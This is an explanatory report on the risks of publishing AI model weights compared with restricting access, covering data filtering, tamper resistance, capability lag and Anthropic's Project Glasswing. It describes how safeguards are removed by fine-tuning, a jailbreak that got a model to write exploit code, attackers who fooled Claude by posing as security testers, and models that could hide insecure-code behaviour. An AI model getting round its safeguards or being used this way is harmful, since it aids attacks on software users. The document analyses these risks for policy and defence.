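A filtered model can still read and explain the missing documents if a user supplies them or connects the model to a search engine that finds them. Filtering therefore works better against a person who doesn't know what to look for than against a trained biologist who has access to the scientific literature.

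It is also unclear how well the result applies to the largest models. A small model usually can't produce a fact that was missing from its training data, but a very capable one might infer it from related facts in biology and chemistry.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to make a finished model's safeguards hard to remove. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published a method in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's further training and adjusts the weights until the simulated attacks fail. In their tests, the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile training.

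Later the same year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one. They found that small changes to the test settings could defeat protections that had looked durable. Their conclusion applied to testing as well as to the methods, because a developer who sees a few attacks fail can easily believe that a model is safer than it is. An attacker who has the weights can make unlimited attempts in private, and needs to succeed only once before he can share the altered copy.

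Tamper resistance may be more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on his own emails isn't trying to get around its safeguards, so he won't try again with different settings if they hold. Even weak protection could keep many such people from unknowingly damaging a model's safeguards. Researchers have mostly measured resistance to deliberate attacks, which are harder to prevent.

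### OpenAI attacks its own model

If no protection is reliable, a developer can assume that somebody will remove all of them and ask how dangerous the model would be then. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of language models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might.

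The resulting model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It was not far ahead of the best open-weight models from other developers, though it did slightly better on some biology tests. OpenAI cited these findings in its decision to publish.

This is a better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting the refusals, because an attacker would remove the refusals first. OpenAI's researchers also knew more about training models than almost any attacker. Three outside groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggested improvements.

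Still, the result will go out of date, because Wallace and colleagues could use only the training methods and tools of mid-2025, while people in 2027 will be able to apply newer methods to the same weights. They also scored the model on tests but did not measure what a person could do with it. Because they judged the model partly against other developers' open-weight models, a series of releases could each pass the test while being slightly more dangerous than the last.

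### Moonshot removes the hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot reported an unusually clear measurement of what removing training data achieves in a leading model. It had noticed that its Kimi models got better at hacking with more training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage where a model practises tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the general programming material, then compared the model with a version trained with both left in.

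In the test, each model tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The Kimi versions Moonshot compared had up to three attempts per task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives these scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, with the hacking data removed | 81.0% |
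| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had raised the score by 57 points, and the removal lowered it by fewer than ten. A model that is good at programming can evidently work out a lot about breaking programs, even when it practises on harmless ones.

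K3 came out on 16 July, according to a joint assessment by British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), and K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. If hacking ability rose steadily in between, the loss from removing the data equals a little over two weeks of progress. Comparing odds of success instead of percentage points, which is fairer near the top of the scale, raises the estimate to about four weeks. These estimates are crude and come from one company's own test, but they suggest that removing data of this kind delays a dangerous ability by weeks when general ability is rising this fast.

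The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* probably has two causes. First, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on filtered data from the beginning, whereas Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, which had already learned from whatever its data contained. Second, knowledge of biological threats consists largely of particular facts, and a filter can find the documents that state them, whereas hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and no developer would remove those from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

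In a separate test with a similar result, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had K3.1 Pro attack simulated company networks. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model to which Anthropic restricts access (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few to say which is better. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, although AISI had done nothing to weaken its safeguards, and each successful attack cost about $42.

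In these attacks the model worked by itself. If that becomes routine, trials that measure how much AI helps a beginner will matter less for hacking, because the beginner will only need to choose a target. But the simulated networks had no staff defending them, and AISI says the results don't show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

### A rule for releasing weights

Moonshot also aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's tests are broadly consistent with this, since two OpenAI models have completed the institute's hardest network and K3.1 Pro has not.

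The rule's merit is that it is public, so outsiders can check whether Moonshot keeps to it. But it compares the wrong things. The host of a closed model can cut off a dishonest customer, and no one can do that once a model is published, so publishing an equally capable model can add a lot of risk without extending the frontier. The rule also lets the companies with closed models decide how dangerous an open-weight model may be, since every advance they make raises Moonshot's limit.

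Moonshot counters that defenders need the same ability, for example to check old software that nobody has reviewed for years. These experiments don't settle that argument, because hardly any measured defence. The study by Yu and colleagues comes closest to doing so, as the people with AI found more weaknesses that an owner could then repair.

### From a trial to real misuse

A randomised trial can show whether AI changes what ordinary people can do, and roughly by how much. The amount of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it. For example, doubling everyone's chance of successfully making a weapon would cause no harm in a city where nobody wants to make one. Trials with volunteers cannot measure how many people want to cause harm.

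Trials are also far too small to detect the events that people fear most. Suppose a published model would let one malicious user in 10,000 cause a catastrophe. Researchers would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, and the Boston trial had 153. Letting participants attempt the real task would also be illegal and immoral, so researchers use harmless substitutes and have to guess how well the results apply to the real task.

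A more practical problem is that trials are slow. The Boston trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months later. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If the gap is similar in biology, an open-weight equivalent of the tested model may be available by the time the results come out. Faster trials on closed models could give governments a warning before that happens.

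None of these trials compared publishing a model with hosting it. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, as did Zhang and colleagues, so their trials measured the marginal risk of AI as a whole. To isolate the risk of publishing weights, researchers would give one group a hosted model with its normal safeguards, a second group the same model without the safeguards, and a third group the best open-weight model already available to download. If the second group did no better than the third, withholding the weights would prevent little. If it did much better than both of the others, the developer would have a specific reason to keep the weights private.

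## What happened when models were released openly

Developers have been publishing capable models since 2023, so there is also a record of how people have used them outside experiments. In 2024, before most of that record existed, researchers and American officials worked out how to judge it.

### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models for one kind of misuse at a time. They first describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Next, they establish how much of the harm already happens without open-weight models and what defences exist. They then look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, compared with older tools or hosted models. Finally, they consider how defenders could adapt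 and state their assumptions. The table shows how they applied these steps to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Free tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot had made over 100,000 images |
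| 3. Existing defences | Owners look for flaws, reward outsiders who report them, and protect systems in layers | Websites can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open-weight model | Several incidents with real victims; users can tailor a model to one person |
| 5. Possible new defences | Defenders can use AI too, and know their own systems better | Few, since the models run on a phone; websites can remove the tailored versions |
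| 6. Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Misuse will continue with models that are already public |
| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found that six were incomplete. One had shown that a model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but people could already find such information online. The concern might still have been justified, but the study couldn't show that publishing weights had made anything worse.

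The framework leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, so it isn't enough to decide whether to publish one. It also covers only dangers that people have already identified. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Several of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

### The American government's advice in 2024

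President Biden asked for advice on open-weight models in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments and replied the following July. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions but didn't rule them out for the future either. The agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models and prepare to act. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

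1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future models, and goes beyond the risk from weights that people can already download.

The third condition exists because nobody can recall published weights. The NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to publish another.

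Even if all three conditions were met, the marginal risks would have to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits to justify a restriction. Officials would set a threshold for each danger in advance. In the NTIA's example, if a model enables someone with a specialised master's degree to build a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier may sell without legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either the weights or the materials.

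The NTIA admitted that under the plan, the evidence for a restriction might arrive too late to be useful, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. The agency therefore wanted officials to test closed models and track how long open-weight models took to match them. It called this time the "policymaking runway", which is the same as the capability lag.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

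In July 2024, when the NTIA gave its advice, Meta published the leading open-weight model, Llama 3.1. Chinese developers have since overtaken Meta. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026. Nine are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The first of the ten was DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before it answers. It caused a sensation, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that no one used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the paper's contrast with the models of summer 2026 is fair. According to the paper, Kimi K3, from Moonshot, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.AI), can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar.

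Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July 2026. Within three days it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computers, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Fable 5. The company published the model's weights on 27 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, was the largest open-weight model so far. Hardly anyone owns a computer that could run it, but other companies could now host it for the customers Moonshot had turned away.

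K3.1 Pro followed in October, and its weights became public on 4 November.

### What users gained

Open-weight models are cheaper than closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but other evidence supports its finding on price. According to The News, an advisory body to the US Congress found that Chinese models lead the usage rankings on two popular platforms because they cost less.

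Users can also keep their data private and adapt the model to their work. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and pays Alibaba nothing. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. Much smaller models are useful where there is no internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis.

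Open release helps researchers in an important way because a downloaded model doesn't change or disappear. Companies that host models regularly retire old ones, and after that nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. Researchers also need the weights to study how a model arrives at its answers. But models described as open often aren't fully open, which limits what researchers gain. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

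### American companies that use Chinese models

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese models. Their report, from a joint investigation by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee on China, focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination.

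They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. The comparison is only partly convincing. Companies can become dependent on a model: DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months. But a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or the Chinese government decides. If China withheld later versions, companies would still have the old model to use while they found another.

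The chairmen's argument about hidden behaviour is stronger. They warn that a Chinese model's security properties may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. For example, a model could write insecure code only for certain customers, and a company that didn't know what went into the model's training would have trouble detecting it. Running the model on American servers keeps data from going directly to China but doesn't remove hidden behaviour.

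The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the main ones include an American programme to build open-weight models, records of which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. So the chairmen want tighter rules on who uses Chinese weights, but they also want developers to publish more American ones.

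The Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, responded within two weeks by urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It said companies across the economy benefit from these models, partly through lower costs. Software companies have an interest in cheap models, but the chairmen's own evidence supports the group's claim about costs.

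In July, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued a joint statement that dealt more directly with safety. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Like Moonshot, they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

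### Misuse of open-weight and hosted models

Fake sexual images are the clearest documented harm from open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues thought that companies hosting a model could prevent this better than those publishing its weights, but hosts don't always try. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. After regulators protested, xAI restricted the feature, which it could do only because it hosted the model.

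Criminals and spies have used both open and hosted models for hacking. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the attacker used a free Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a hosted model, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers had told the model that they were carrying out legitimate security tests. Anthropic closed their accounts and warned the victims.

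The House chairmen say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from hosted American models and train their own models on them. This kind of training, called distillation, is often legitimate. The chairmen believe much of China's apparent progress depends on it. If they are right, competitors can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers even when its weights are private, and open-weight models will catch up faster.

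These cases can't show which kind of model people misuse more. Anthropic knew about the attack because it could see what its customers were doing. When a criminal runs a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer sees nothing, and investigators find out only if he leaves evidence. Nobody knows the true detection rates, but to take invented figures, if half the serious misuse of hosted models became known and only 5% of the serious misuse of downloaded ones did, 50 known cases with hosted models would mean 100 real ones, and ten known cases with downloaded models would mean 200.

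Classifying a case can be just as hard. DeepSeek offers its models for download and through its own servers, so the South Korean attack counts as misuse of published weights only if the attacker's tool used a downloaded copy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that searching for software flaws isn't necessarily misuse, since security staff do it every day. Even a host with complete records therefore has to guess at its customers' intentions.

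### How researchers measure the capability lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a researcher takes an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finds the date when a closed model first reached that score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counting only closed models that the public could use.

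| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

When K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same score at the start of September. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Quoting only release-day figures therefore makes open-weight models look less far behind than they usually are.

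The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October 2026 the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Timing explains part of the difference from Raschka's figure. The best open-weight model in Epoch's comparison, GLM-5.3, had been out since August, so its lag was probably four or five months when it was released. The weights of K3.1 Pro were not yet public.

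Hacking is also narrower than the mix of abilities in a general index, and developers don't improve at everything equally fast. The measured lag depends on which closed models are used, too. AISI matched K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from June that Raschka's method would leave out, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after that model. AISI concludes that the lag in hacking has broadly held since July.

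A single index can be misleading about how far open models lag behind the frontier. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe this result, because the average lag over 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

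The danger can grow even if the lag stays the same, because open-weight models become far more capable within a year. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, therefore argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do as well as how far behind they are.

### What a lag gives defenders

The lag between closed and open-weight models helps defenders if they can repair flaws before attackers get an open-weight model that finds them. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders spend 30 days finding and sorting them, then write five repairs a day, and users take 30 days to install each repair. If the lag is L days, where L is between 60 and 260, defenders will have protected users from 5 × (L − 60) flaws when it ends.

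| Lag | Flaws repaired in time | Repairs needed per day to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, close to Raschka's estimate | 150 | 33 |
| 200 days, close to Epoch's | 700 | 7 |

These numbers are also invented, but they show why a short lag helps defenders much less than its length suggests. The longer lag is just over twice the length of the shorter one, but defenders repair almost five times as many flaws. With the 90-day lag, searching and installing take up two-thirds of the time, so if defenders had to wait a month to use the closed model, they would repair nothing in time. If users installed repairs in ten days instead of 30, defenders would repair 250 flaws instead of 150.

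The example is too optimistic in one respect, because a repair can show attackers where a flaw is. Open-source projects often publish a repair in their code before users receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test for Epoch in which GLM-5.3 turned such repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. A user would only have had to click once, and Firefox has over 200 million users. Finding the flaws from scratch would have been harder, so attackers may be able to use a weaker model than the one that first found them. Projects could respond by shipping repairs as soon as they publish them.

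Slow repair already seems to be a problem. In October 2026 so many critical flaws came to light that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. He supports open models but was reconsidering how much they add to the danger. However, the number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of harm because it also rises when defenders search harder. Nobody has shown how many of October's flaws came from open-weight models.

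### Whether the evidence now meets the conditions of 2024

For hacking, later evidence probably meets the NTIA's three conditions. Open-weight models can now do things that the free hacking tools of 2024 could not do on their own, such as turning a software fix into a working attack. Publishing the weights also matters because, the House chairmen report, people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level AISI measured, so it added to what people could already download. The next model would have to go further to meet this third condition. The low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave automated flaw-finding is therefore out of date, although the advantage they assumed for defenders still holds for those with early access to closed models.

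The evidence about biological weapons is weaker. The Boston laboratory trial didn't show that AI helped beginners finish the work, and there is no documented attack with an open-weight model. By contrast, the harm from fake sexual images is real and widespread, but restricting new weights would do little about it because suitable models are already on people's phones. Laws against making the images and pressure on websites that host them would probably help more.

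Even for hacking, nobody has shown that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits, which was the NTIA's test for restrictions. Researchers can put a price on an attack, but they have no comparable figure for the flaws that defenders found with the same models, or for what businesses saved. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The NTIA had warned that restrictions depend on agreement between countries. An American ban would not bind Moonshot or Zhipu, which produce the most capable open-weight models.

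Officials would also have to work faster. The NTIA took nine months to produce its advice, which is longer than either Raschka's or Epoch's estimate of the lag.

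## What happened when access was limited to approved users

Some developers have given access to a model only to selected people, or to them before the public. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

### The nine-month delay of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening with fluent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news articles, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November.

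While OpenAI delayed publishing the larger versions of GPT-2, it shared their weights with outside research groups under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason to publish the largest version. Another group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

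That is fairly good evidence that the smaller versions did little harm, but weaker evidence about whether the delay was necessary, because few people would have noticed the misuse OpenAI feared. The company had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but nobody was running it across the internet.

OpenAI also didn't control how long the delay lasted. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size and design as OpenAI's. They estimated that anyone could repeat the work for about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI's restriction was therefore effective for about six months, and its last eleven weeks probably protected very little.

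OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. It hosted the model from June 2020 and, for 17 months, approved customers from a waiting list. Anthropic chose the same basic arrangement in 2026 for a far more capable model.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first.

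The company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose them itself, though maintainers of open-source software could apply. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

The partners sent requests to a hosted model and never received the weights, the training code or the data, so they were approved users rather than custodians.

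The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

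In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The 200 it had approved were at most about one in a thousand of that number.

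### How many flaws people repaired

Anthropic later said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic thinks the true impact was at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check this or find out how many flaws the partners repaired, because companies usually fix their own software quietly.

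The record for open-source software is much better. Anthropic itself scans this software, pays outside security firms to review what its models find, and reports the results to maintainers. The table shows the progress of this work as of 2 November, according to Anthropic's public dashboard.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
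| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May Anthropic said that many maintainers were already overloaded and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. That spring, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that these businesses were fixing their own code, while most open-source repairs depend on volunteers. Access to the most capable model seems to have mattered less than having staff with the time and authority to change the software.

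Security specialist Bruce Schneier criticized the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests are evidence against this, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. But his complaint about details is reasonable. Anthropic withholds them until a fix is available or a deadline passes, which protects users but leaves outsiders unable to judge most of the findings.

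The criticism grew in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 repairs, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's figure is much higher, at 629, because it includes repairs by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report, while VulnCheck counted only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's register. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone. Even the higher figure is small compared with the number of reports.

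Many of the reports also seem to have been poor. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Stenberg received 45 reports and analysed 34. He found that 19 described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as low in severity. An analysis that Cornelißen cites found that Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings were confirmed as real, but that figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't think are worth fixing.

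VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders repaired the important ones in time, which was the purpose of the project. The count alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In October, Anthropic announced the Cyber Mission, a wider effort to protect infrastructure, and conceded that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). A month later it shortened the private notice it gives before publishing a flaw. Starting in January 2027, the notice will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Limiting Mythos to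 approved users gave people extra time to repair flaws only while nobody else's model could find them, and Anthropic now assumes that this time is short. The new deadlines will be hard on the volunteers, who had repaired few of the flaws under the old ones.

### One model with two sets of filters

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small number of Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5. Fable had much stronger safeguards.

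The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a user's requests and the model's answers and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to also block many harmless requests. As a result, a user who tricks the classifiers a little will usually get only a harmless answer. Such tricks are called jailbreaks, and they can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of behaviours.

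The public could therefore use the rest of the model's abilities without waiting for approval. But only filters and monitoring kept hundreds of millions of people from using the restricted abilities. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak of Fable, but that somebody would probably find one eventually. If that happened, Anthropic could repair the filters or switch the model off.

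### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

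| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The government bars all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 26 June | The government lets more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

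The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with older and weaker models. Several of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

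If those tests were sound, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the tests are simple to repeat, and Anthropic says the government's own testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks ordinary programming more often. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A developer couldn't tell from that phrase what its next model would have to do to avoid the same controls.

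Anthropic and several partners are drafting a clearer standard. They would score a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion.

Nationality was a poor way to decide whom to trust. The order barred foreign engineers at the company that had built the model but would have allowed access to any American criminal with an account. US Army investigators made a similar mistake in 1940 when they advised against employing Fermi and Szilard on secret work. A list of approved organisations is a better test, and the government switched to one after two weeks. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* describes the first organisations the government readmitted as American ones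 it deemed trustworthy.

Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating over their access on 30 June. According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), only some verified American organisations could use the next version, Mythos 5.1, until October. If so, a European water company that Anthropic had judged important enough to approve in June may have spent the summer without the newest model.

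The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, which would be extremely valuable if the model were really dangerous. But it also shows that every customer of a hosted model depends on the developer and its government. A company running a downloaded model could have kept using it without interruption on 12 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of the people who use AI.

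### Giving people the results without the model

In August Anthropic tried another way to reach more defenders. It let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and let security companies build the model into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers using these products receive only a particular result, such as a proposed repair or a security alert, and cannot type in a request for an attack.

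This avoids much of the difficulty of choosing qualified people. A hospital with no security expert can benefit, and Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether to trust everyone who works there. A dishonest customer could still scan stolen code, or work out an attack from a proposed repair. The method also doesn't help people who must direct the model freely to do their job, such as testers who break into a company's network with its permission.

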